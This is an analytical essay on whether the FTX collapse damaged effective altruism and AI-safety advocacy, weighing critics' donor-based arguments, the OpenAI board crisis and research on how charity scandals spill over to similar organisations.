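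On the EA Forum, the person who reposted the essay proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement in major outlets. Another member dismissed such articles as "bad-faith hit-pieces" but called the database a waste of effective altruists' time and expected it to repel careful readers. A third disagreed with the essay's view that safety research serves its funders' financial interests, but thought the best way to disprove it was to work on the harms the essay described, such as the carbon footprint of AI training and the exploitation of workers who produce datasets.

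MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* had made much the same case on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before FTX went bankrupt, objecting that a small set of technocrats and billionaire donors was making decisions for everyone else. Luke Kemp, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, told the magazine that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" favoured ideas that matched it, perhaps unconsciously, and that researchers had to use the funders' language to get money. Kemp was a longtermist by some definitions, so he was unlikely to be dismissing the future. Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that funds climate groups, objected that people do not get very rich without others losing something.

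The article treated Bankman-Fried as one solvent donor among several. It reported that Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI, many times what FTX gave. FTX's collapse removed one donor and left the field more dependent on the largest. The complaint about concentrated funding was therefore more accurate after the scandal, for reasons unrelated to fraud.

Defenders reply that an argument about donors can't show that the warnings are false. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, said in 2025 that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is correct about the truth of the warnings, but a person can believe that AI might cause extinction and still object that a handful of donors decide how many researchers study that risk compared with surveillance or bias.

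### Critics who set the fraud aside

Crary (2023) provides the clearest case for the removal test because she applied a version of it herself. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she recounted the money that linked FTX to MacAskill, including commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. She agreed with those who blamed longtermists for flattering rich donors and ignoring where their wealth came from, but called this critique "desperately incomplete". She considered the suspected fraud of supporters like Bankman-Fried "a sideshow to the main event".

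Her own argument was that longtermism neglects present injustice and protects the economic system that produces both the injustice and the donors. Longtermists compare outcomes from a detached viewpoint and add up wellbeing across people and time, she argued, so preventing extinction can outweigh almost any present suffering. She argued that this method leaves out history and institutions, without which people cannot understand racism or exploitation. She thought this criticism would hold even if longtermism's supporters obeyed every law.

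Some effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements and use qualitative evidence. Crary answers that their detached viewpoint would still keep them from seeing injustice. Readers who accept that viewpoint for comparing charities may find her conclusion too strong, but the FTX collapse doesn't strengthen or weaken either side's argument.

Gebru and Torres made a broader argument in a 2024 paper about "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven belief systems that include transhumanism, rationalism, EA and longtermism. They argue that these ideas, which they trace back to eugenics, motivate much of the effort to build AGI, as explained in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists Bankman-Fried and seven other current and former billionaires who subscribe to the ideas or share their vision. The commentator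 Morris instead used TESCREAL to help explain the FTX fraud.

The list also includes Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and one of the best-known opponents of warnings about AI. A category that contains both him and Moskovitz may help explain why rich people care about AGI, but not why Moskovitz funds the warnings and Andreessen attacks them. Brennan asked in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative.

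In an October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen attacked AI safety without relying on FTX. He argued that people who slow AI down are no better than murderers because they delay technology that could save lives. That month, a Naked Capitalism post claimed that AI companies had few natural defences against smaller rivals and were spreading panic so that the government would let only "safe hands" build the technology. Apart from the Politico passage it quoted, the post mentioned Bankman-Fried only in a footnote, which complained that he should have tarnished EA permanently. One reader recalled Andreessen telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that large technology companies wanted regulation because they expected to staff the regulator.

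### Investors and officials against Anthropic

David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, took up this argument in 2025, though his criticism did not depend on FTX. That May he said on the All-In podcast that job losses and loss of control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them and had an agenda. In October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to shape the rules for its own benefit, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring account. By August 2026 he was calling Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences.

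In November 2025, Sacks claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, with money from Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and others (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to a few EA donors. She identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. If the $1 billion covers only grants, the $30 million that FTX had earmarked for AI safety is about 3% of it, so about $970 million would remain without Bankman-Fried.

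His evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the poll can't isolate the effect of donations. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum recognised AI's risks.

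Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 made EA a term of abuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the department had given the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to allow unrestricted use of its models. When it refused, Hegseth mocked its "defective altruism" and accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations, according to Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*. Wiblin later grouped the critics' complaints about Anthropic and its defenders into charges of hypocrisy, naivety and hostility to democracy. None of these charges depends on FTX. Musk's remark about "FTX energy", two days after Hegseth's post, was about Anthropic's character and had little to do with who should control military AI.

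The most substantial accusation came in September 2026, after Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic. Charities financed by Moskovitz support METR, and he had put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, so those charities might benefit if METR's reports made Anthropic more valuable. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* said it had not checked the claim and that the post had given several observers "SBF flashbacks". It also acknowledged that nobody accused Amodei of stealing deposits.

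Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although the companies let it use their models for free. These replies rule out simple bribery, but a foundation can still want its assets to grow. That concern is the same with or without FTX, and disclosure and a wider range of funders would be reasonable remedies.

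Arvinte's Romanian article *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (2026) retells a New York Post report that tied METR to Bankman-Fried through his support for EA and his early investment in Anthropic. METR had a more direct link, as it grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had returned its FTX grant. Even that link shows little about METR's independence in 2026, because FTX had been bankrupt for nearly four years by then.

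By 2025 the donor argument's premises had changed less than its supporters had. Gebru and Sacks both pointed to money from a few rich believers. In 2022 Gebru thought that this EA money was speeding up a harmful race to build AI, but by 2025 Sacks thought that it was holding American AI back. Many AI ethicists also wanted rules for existing systems, while Sacks opposed most regulation.

On 18 September 2026 both kinds of critic used Bankman-Fried against Anthropic. Strom called him the company's godfather. Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's expected stock market listing would send billions of dollars to EA, then began a list of the movement's failings by claiming it had "produced" Bankman-Fried. The warning about the listing doesn't depend on him, and by then there was a larger fortune to worry about. According to Protos,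 Forbes had estimated that Moskovitz donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion.

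## Can the effect of FTX be separated from other events of the time?

The effect of FTX can be only partly separated from other events. Some measurements of effective altruism (EA) allow a reasonable guess at how FTX affected it, but no figure on support for the AI warnings allows a similar guess. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and GPT-4 in March 2023. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning publicly about AI. These events drew attention to AI risk while FTX may have been lowering trust in some of the people who talked about it.

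Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT alone would have raised donations to AI risk groups by 50%, and that the FTX collapse made them 10% lower than they would otherwise have been. Donations would rise by 35%, because 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. They would rise by the same amount if ChatGPT raised them by 35% and the collapse had no effect. Growth in 2023 therefore doesn't by itself rule out damage from FTX.

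### ChatGPT and the movement's other troubles

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, the same month as the FTX bankruptcy, so their effects are hard to separate in monthly figures. The drop in EA's newsletter subscribers and donors understates the damage from FTX if publicity about AI brought people to EA, but overstates it if that publicity drew people who would once have come through EA straight into AI safety.

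Surveys that ask members about the FTX crisis by name avoid this problem, since ChatGPT gave nobody a reason to distrust the movement's leaders. But people may misjudge why they changed their minds. "The FTX crisis" also covers the fraud, the lost money and the leaders' reaction. In the comments on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, one member said he had lost some trust because leaders stopped communicating, citing legal reasons, and proposed no major changes. Others evidently disagreed, since 47% of the members surveyed in December 2022 thought the community had responded well so far and 21% thought it had not.

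Other controversies followed within weeks. People criticised the purchase of a £15 million manor house near Oxford for EA conferences. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work had helped to inspire longtermism, apologised for an email about race that he had sent in the 1990s. In February TIME reported allegations of sexual harassment within the movement. A reader of the June 2023 summary asked whether anyone would study how these controversies had affected public opinion. A co-author replied that they knew of no plans to do so, and doubted that a survey would pick up Bostrom's email when so few respondents mentioned FTX, which had received far more coverage.

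That argument is fair for the general public but weaker for journalists, AI researchers and policy staff, who might have followed several of these stories. In Citation Needed, Molly White used both the manor and Bankman-Fried to criticize wealthy people in the movement for calling themselves altruists while spending on themselves. A reader who accepted her view could not say how much of that view came from FTX.

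### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, 15 days after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and many investors and technologists blamed the movement for nearly wrecking the company, though the board had not given fear of AI as its reason.

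The FTX collapse raised suspicions that effective altruists might be dishonest, or poor judges of people. After the OpenAI affair, the concern was that they might use a position of trust to act on their beliefs about AI, at the expense of investors and employees. This concern bears more directly on AI risk groups, which were asking governments and companies to give people with such beliefs more influence. The OpenAI affair could therefore have hurt these groups more than FTX did among the executives and officials they were trying to persuade.

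The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 can't have affected the reception of the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Bletchley Park summit, which all came earlier. But Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction came in the same month, so either event could explain a difference between a survey from October 2023 and one from December. Evidence from 2024 onwards has the same problem.

Nobody seems to have counted how often critics cited each event afterwards. White's essay, published soon after the OpenAI crisis, mentions both. She presents fraud as the extreme case of what EA reasoning can justify, and the OpenAI dispute as the news that brought a rival movement, effective accelerationism, to public attention. She doesn't blame EA for the dismissal, and she complains that the affair led people to treat the AI debate as a contest between the two movements.

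Critics were still citing Bankman-Fried long after the OpenAI affair, including David Sacks in 2025 and Elon Musk and Émile P. Torres in 2026. A convicted fraudster is a simpler example than a boardroom dispute whose causes people still contest. But these examples can't show which event came up more often, because a search for FTX misses critics who cited only OpenAI.

### When one charity's scandal harms another

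Another way to estimate the effect is to use research on how a scandal at one charity usually affects similar organisations. No one seems to have published a systematic review of this spillover, and the findings of individual studies conflict.

*Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) describes two opposing effects that one charity's disgrace can have on similar charities. Donors can rarely check a charity's work, so they may judge it by similar charities, and one charity's disgrace then harms the others. But donors who give up on the disgraced charity may send their money to a similar one instead. Donation data show only the net result.

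Grant and Potoski studied 3,120 charities from 1993 to 2008, using ratings of zero to four stars from the American website Charity Navigator. They grouped charities that had the same kind of mission in the same state. When the average published rating of a charity's group fell by one star, donations to that charity fell by about 3.6%. They also used tax forms to work out what unrated charities would have scored, and donations to those charities did not change with their groups' ratings.

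One explanation is that donors didn't know which charities belonged together until Charity Navigator listed them on the same page. A later version of the analysis, covering 3,413 charities, suggested instead that the charities adjusted their fundraising when the ratings appeared. If the first explanation is right, an article that calls an AI risk group part of EA works rather like Charity Navigator's list. Most early reports on the warnings did not describe the groups that way.

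Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, found the opposite effect. Bad news about one charity increased donations to charities with similar missions. Xu used media coverage to identify large shocks to charities' reputations, and the wording of mission statements to identify similar charities. The effect did not appear when charities were grouped into broad categories such as "health" or "environment", which suggests that donors look for a close replacement.

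The Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal benefited some other churches and hurt charities that carried the Church's name. Hungerman (2011), in *Substitution and Stigma*, estimated that the scandal caused the Church to lose 2 million American members and sent more than $3 billion in donations to other faiths. Baptist churches gained significantly, but the Episcopal Church, whose worship is much closer to Catholicism, did not. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of a 2015 study by Bottan and Perez-Truglia, Catholic charities providing social services lost about 12.9% of their donations in ZIP codes where an accusation had come to light.

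These findings may be compatible if donors look for another charity that serves the same cause but avoid any that seems to share whatever caused the scandal. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* describes how a crisis is more likely to spread to companies that seem to share the attribute behind it. It also gives the example of a boycott of French products that did not affect French brands without French-sounding names. In experiments, people who felt betrayed by one member of a group trusted a new member of that group less, even when little more than a name connected the two, but the distrust did not extend to outsiders.

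On this view, the FTX collapse should have harmed groups that called themselves effective altruist more than groups that only worked on AI risk. It might even have helped an AI risk group with no ties to effective altruism, if donors who had lost faith in the movement were looking for somewhere else to give. The research therefore doesn't predict a single effect on AI safety as a whole.

| Source | Event | Effect |
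| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant and Potoski | Similar charities' average rating falls by one star | Donations fall by about 3.6% |
| Xu | Bad news about one charity | Donations to charities with similar missions rise |
| Hungerman | Catholic abuse scandal | Other faiths gain over $3 billion |
| UCLA Anderson Review | Accusation against a local priest | Catholic social-service charities lose about 12.9% of donations |

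### Isolated or systemic?

People also ask whether a scandal reflects one organisation's fault or a problem across its field. In *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, Chang and Rim (2026) tested this in two experiments, one about a breach of integrity and one about a failure of competence. Participants who blamed the whole industry for a crisis thought worse of other organisations in it. This effect was stronger when participants learned that similar crises were common in the industry, and weaker when they learned that the organisation at fault had been in trouble before, because they then blamed that organisation.

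TIME's report on the early complaints about Bankman-Fried could therefore have made the fraud look like the result of one man's character, but also like a fault of the movement, because its leaders had failed to act on the complaints. The controversies of early 2023 could have strengthened the second impression, although they involved different kinds of wrongdoing from the fraud, and the experiments dealt with crises that resembled each other. If so, FTX did more harm because of the manor, the email and the harassment reports than it would have done alone, and there is no separate share of the damage for a researcher to measure.

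### Does public distancing help?

Several AI risk groups and their leaders avoided the EA label, a strategy the boycott example supports. But research on companies in crisis suggests that what an organisation says matters less than what people think it did. A meta-analysis of 35 investigations published between 1990 and 2015 found that an organisation's reputation had a correlation of −0.54 with how responsible people held it for a crisis, and 0.23 with how it responded. These correlations correspond to about 29% and 5% of the variation in reputation.

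These figures concern organisations at the centre of a crisis, so they apply only roughly to those less directly involved. They suggest that returning its FTX grant would have protected the Alignment Research Center better than denying any connection to effective altruism, because returning the money changed what people could hold it responsible for.

*No Organization Is an Island*, by Hua, Wu and Niu, reports an experiment with 422 people on organisations caught up in somebody else's crisis. Participants held an organisation less responsible when its own past crisis was further away, and were then less angry with it and rated its reputation higher. An FTX grant may likewise have looked less bad by the time the estate went to court over it than it did in December 2022.

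### The Oxfam scandal

The best-documented recent charity scandal began in February 2018, when The Times reported that staff of Oxfam GB, one of Britain's largest aid charities, had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and that Oxfam had covered it up. Clarke, in *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal*, reports that cancelled or reduced donations cost it £14 million over the following year. It also temporarily lost access to government funding worth £22 million a year, and cut 220 jobs. Yet its total income rose by 1.6%, to £434.1 million. The total doesn't show the damage from the scandal, and AI funding in 2023 might likewise not show the effect of FTX.

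The reaction to Oxfam's Haiti scandal also lasted longer than the charity expected. According to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018), as many regular donors left in six months as would normally leave in a year. Oxfam's fundraising director said the charity had wrongly assumed in March that the reaction was over. Rethink Priorities surveyed the American public about EA three to four months after FTX failed, which may have been too early to capture the whole effect.

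The evidence that other British charities suffered is weaker. Clarke points to Sport Relief, a televised appeal for causes in Britain and overseas, which raised £38 million on the night in March 2018, 31% less than the £55 million it raised in 2016. But one evening's appeal can do badly for many reasons. He also notes that donations to all British charities fell by £200 million, from £10.3 billion to £10.1 billion, and suggests that the scandal and a wider weariness with giving may together explain the fall. A drop of about 2% could also easily have other causes.

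Trust in charities as a whole doesn't seem to have collapsed. UK Fundraising (2019) published polling in which half of British adults said they trusted Cancer Research throughout the period. The share who trusted Oxfam rose from one in eight in March 2018 to one in four by June 2019, but that rise began at the low point of the scandal, so it doesn't show that Oxfam had regained its earlier standing. However, Scurlock, Dolsak and Prakash's *Recovering from Scandals* compared positive and negative sentiment in 6,794 tweets about Oxfam and Save the Children, and Clarke cites it as evidence that Oxfam's credibility had not recovered after six months.

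Existing opponents used the scandal much as critics of EA later used FTX. The Daily Mail attacked the whole aid industry as greedy and predatory, while the Guardian columnist Afua Hirsch linked the abuse to a "white saviour mentality" in aid. Opponents on the right and left had different complaints, both of which predated the Haiti scandal.

### How far these findings transfer

Oxfam's scandal spread partly because journalists and regulators found abuse at other aid charities, including Save the Children. The AI risk groups were in a better position than those charities because no one accused them of taking part in the fraud. *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions* (Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues, 2020) found that the public tends to react more harshly to misconduct by a nonprofit than to the same misconduct by a company. FTX was a company, but people who had admired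 Bankman-Fried for his giving may have felt as disappointed as they would after a charity scandal.

Another difference is that Oxfam itself did wrong, whereas FTX was a donor. *Reputation spillover effects from grant‐providing institutions* is the closest study of how a donor's reputation affects the groups it funds. In its experiment, citizens were given different information about a nonprofit's funders and asked how willing they were to donate to it. Knowing about a foundation changed their willingness, but knowing about a prominent government department did not. So a funder's reputation can affect the groups it funds, provided people know about the grant. In the spring of 2023, few people knew that FTX had funded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

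Publicity may also determine whether the guilty organisation loses donations. Mayo (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctioning in the Nonprofit Sector*, studied Charity Navigator's notices about misconduct at 177 charities. On average the notices had no detectable effect on donations, but where media coverage increased, donations fell by 30%. FTX received enormous coverage, but very little of it was about its grants to AI risk groups.

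These percentages are hard to apply to AI risk groups, mainly because those groups didn't depend on thousands of small donors. One well-informed funder, Open Philanthropy, could outweigh any public reaction, and it had its own reasons to keep funding them. Donations are also an imperfect measure of trust, since someone who stops giving to Oxfam can still believe its reports of a famine, and someone who would never donate to CAIS might believe its warnings about extinction.

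### Comparing AI with pandemic preparedness

FTX money also supported pandemic prevention, another longtermist cause, but ChatGPT did not draw public attention to that cause as it did to AI risk. If the collapse had damaged everyone associated with FTX, the damage should be easier to see there.

Bankman-Fried had stronger ties in Washington to advocates of pandemic prevention than to advocates of AI safety, through his brother's lobbying group and his spending on Carrick Flynn's race for Congress. The Future Fund had also awarded more for work on biological and other catastrophes than for work on AI.

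The US government's record on pandemic preparedness after the collapse is mixed. Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, about six weeks after the bankruptcy, as part of a large spending law. The act created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which opened in the summer of 2023. But that September Congress let parts of the main law on preparing for health emergencies expire. Pandemic preparedness received far less attention that year than AI, which was the subject of a British government summit and an executive order by President Biden.

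These events don't show how the advocates fared. The act was already before Congress when FTX failed, so its passage shows at most that the scandal did not stop a well-advanced bill. The later setback could have come from exhaustion with COVID-19, whose official emergency in the United States ended in May 2023, or from ordinary disputes over spending. Nobody seems to have tracked the pandemic groups' donations, staff and meetings with officials before and after the collapse.

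Even good data on pandemic donations would need careful interpretation. In the earlier invented example, ChatGPT raised AI donations by 50% and FTX cut them by 10%, so they rose by 35% overall. If FTX also cut pandemic donations by 10% and nothing else affected them, they would stand at 90% of their old level, and a researcher would correctly estimate the effect of FTX. But if weariness with COVID-19 cut them by a further 10%, they would stand at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The researcher would then attribute a 19% loss to FTX and a 67% gain to ChatGPT, because 1.35 / 0.81 ≈ 1.67.

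Comparing pandemic groups with global health charities, which had EA support but had relied much less on FTX, could separate some of the effect of FTX's money from a general fall in giving. However, any damage to EA's reputation would have affected the global health charities too.

### Groups with and without FTX money

CAIS and the Alignment Research Center, which both received FTX grants, became partners of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023, while the heads of the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part in the US Senate's closed forums. So a known FTX grant did not keep a group away from officials, and the groups better known for their warnings than for any tie to FTX don't seem to have had an advantage.

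This is not a proper comparison, because it is unclear whether either institute also received money from FTX. CAIS was also new and growing quickly, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had existed for two decades. The Future Fund probably picked groups that other donors would have liked, so those groups might have done better than average even without FTX.

Even a comparison free of these problems would measure only the harm from taking the money. If officials distrusted everyone in AI safety a little more because of Bankman-Fried, groups with and without his grants would suffer equally, and the comparison would find no effect. Comparing groups by the size of their grants, rather than by whether they had one, might be more informative. But there are too few large recipients to reveal a pattern, and the largest known nonprofit recipient, CAIS, soon received a grant of similar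 size from Open Philanthropy.

### Fundraising for EA and for single causes

The most relevant comparison is between fundraising for EA itself and fundraising for particular causes. The June 2023 summary's "best guess" was that FTX had hurt fundraising for community building but had little effect on fundraising for single causes. This difference is what the research on names and shared attributes would predict. It also helps to rule out a general shortage of money as the explanation, since inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices should have hurt both kinds of fundraising.

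But the guess rests on anecdotes from fundraisers, who would have heard more from the donors who stayed than from those who quietly left. The anecdotes were also about major donors, who know the organisations they support and can tell a malaria charity from the effective altruism movement. The summary included no figures for either kind of fundraising.

EA Funds donors choose a cause but give under the EA name, and their number fell after the collapse. The fall suggests that the name, or the movement's recruiting, mattered as well as the cause, though the figures don't show whether the donors who left stopped giving or gave to the same causes elsewhere.

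ChatGPT again complicates the comparison for AI. Groups raising money for AI safety in 2023 benefited from the surge of interest, so steady donations could hide a loss caused by FTX. Malaria and animal welfare charities had no such surge, so their fundraising would better show whether donors still supported EA's causes after losing faith in the movement. The summary did not separate these charities from AI safety groups.
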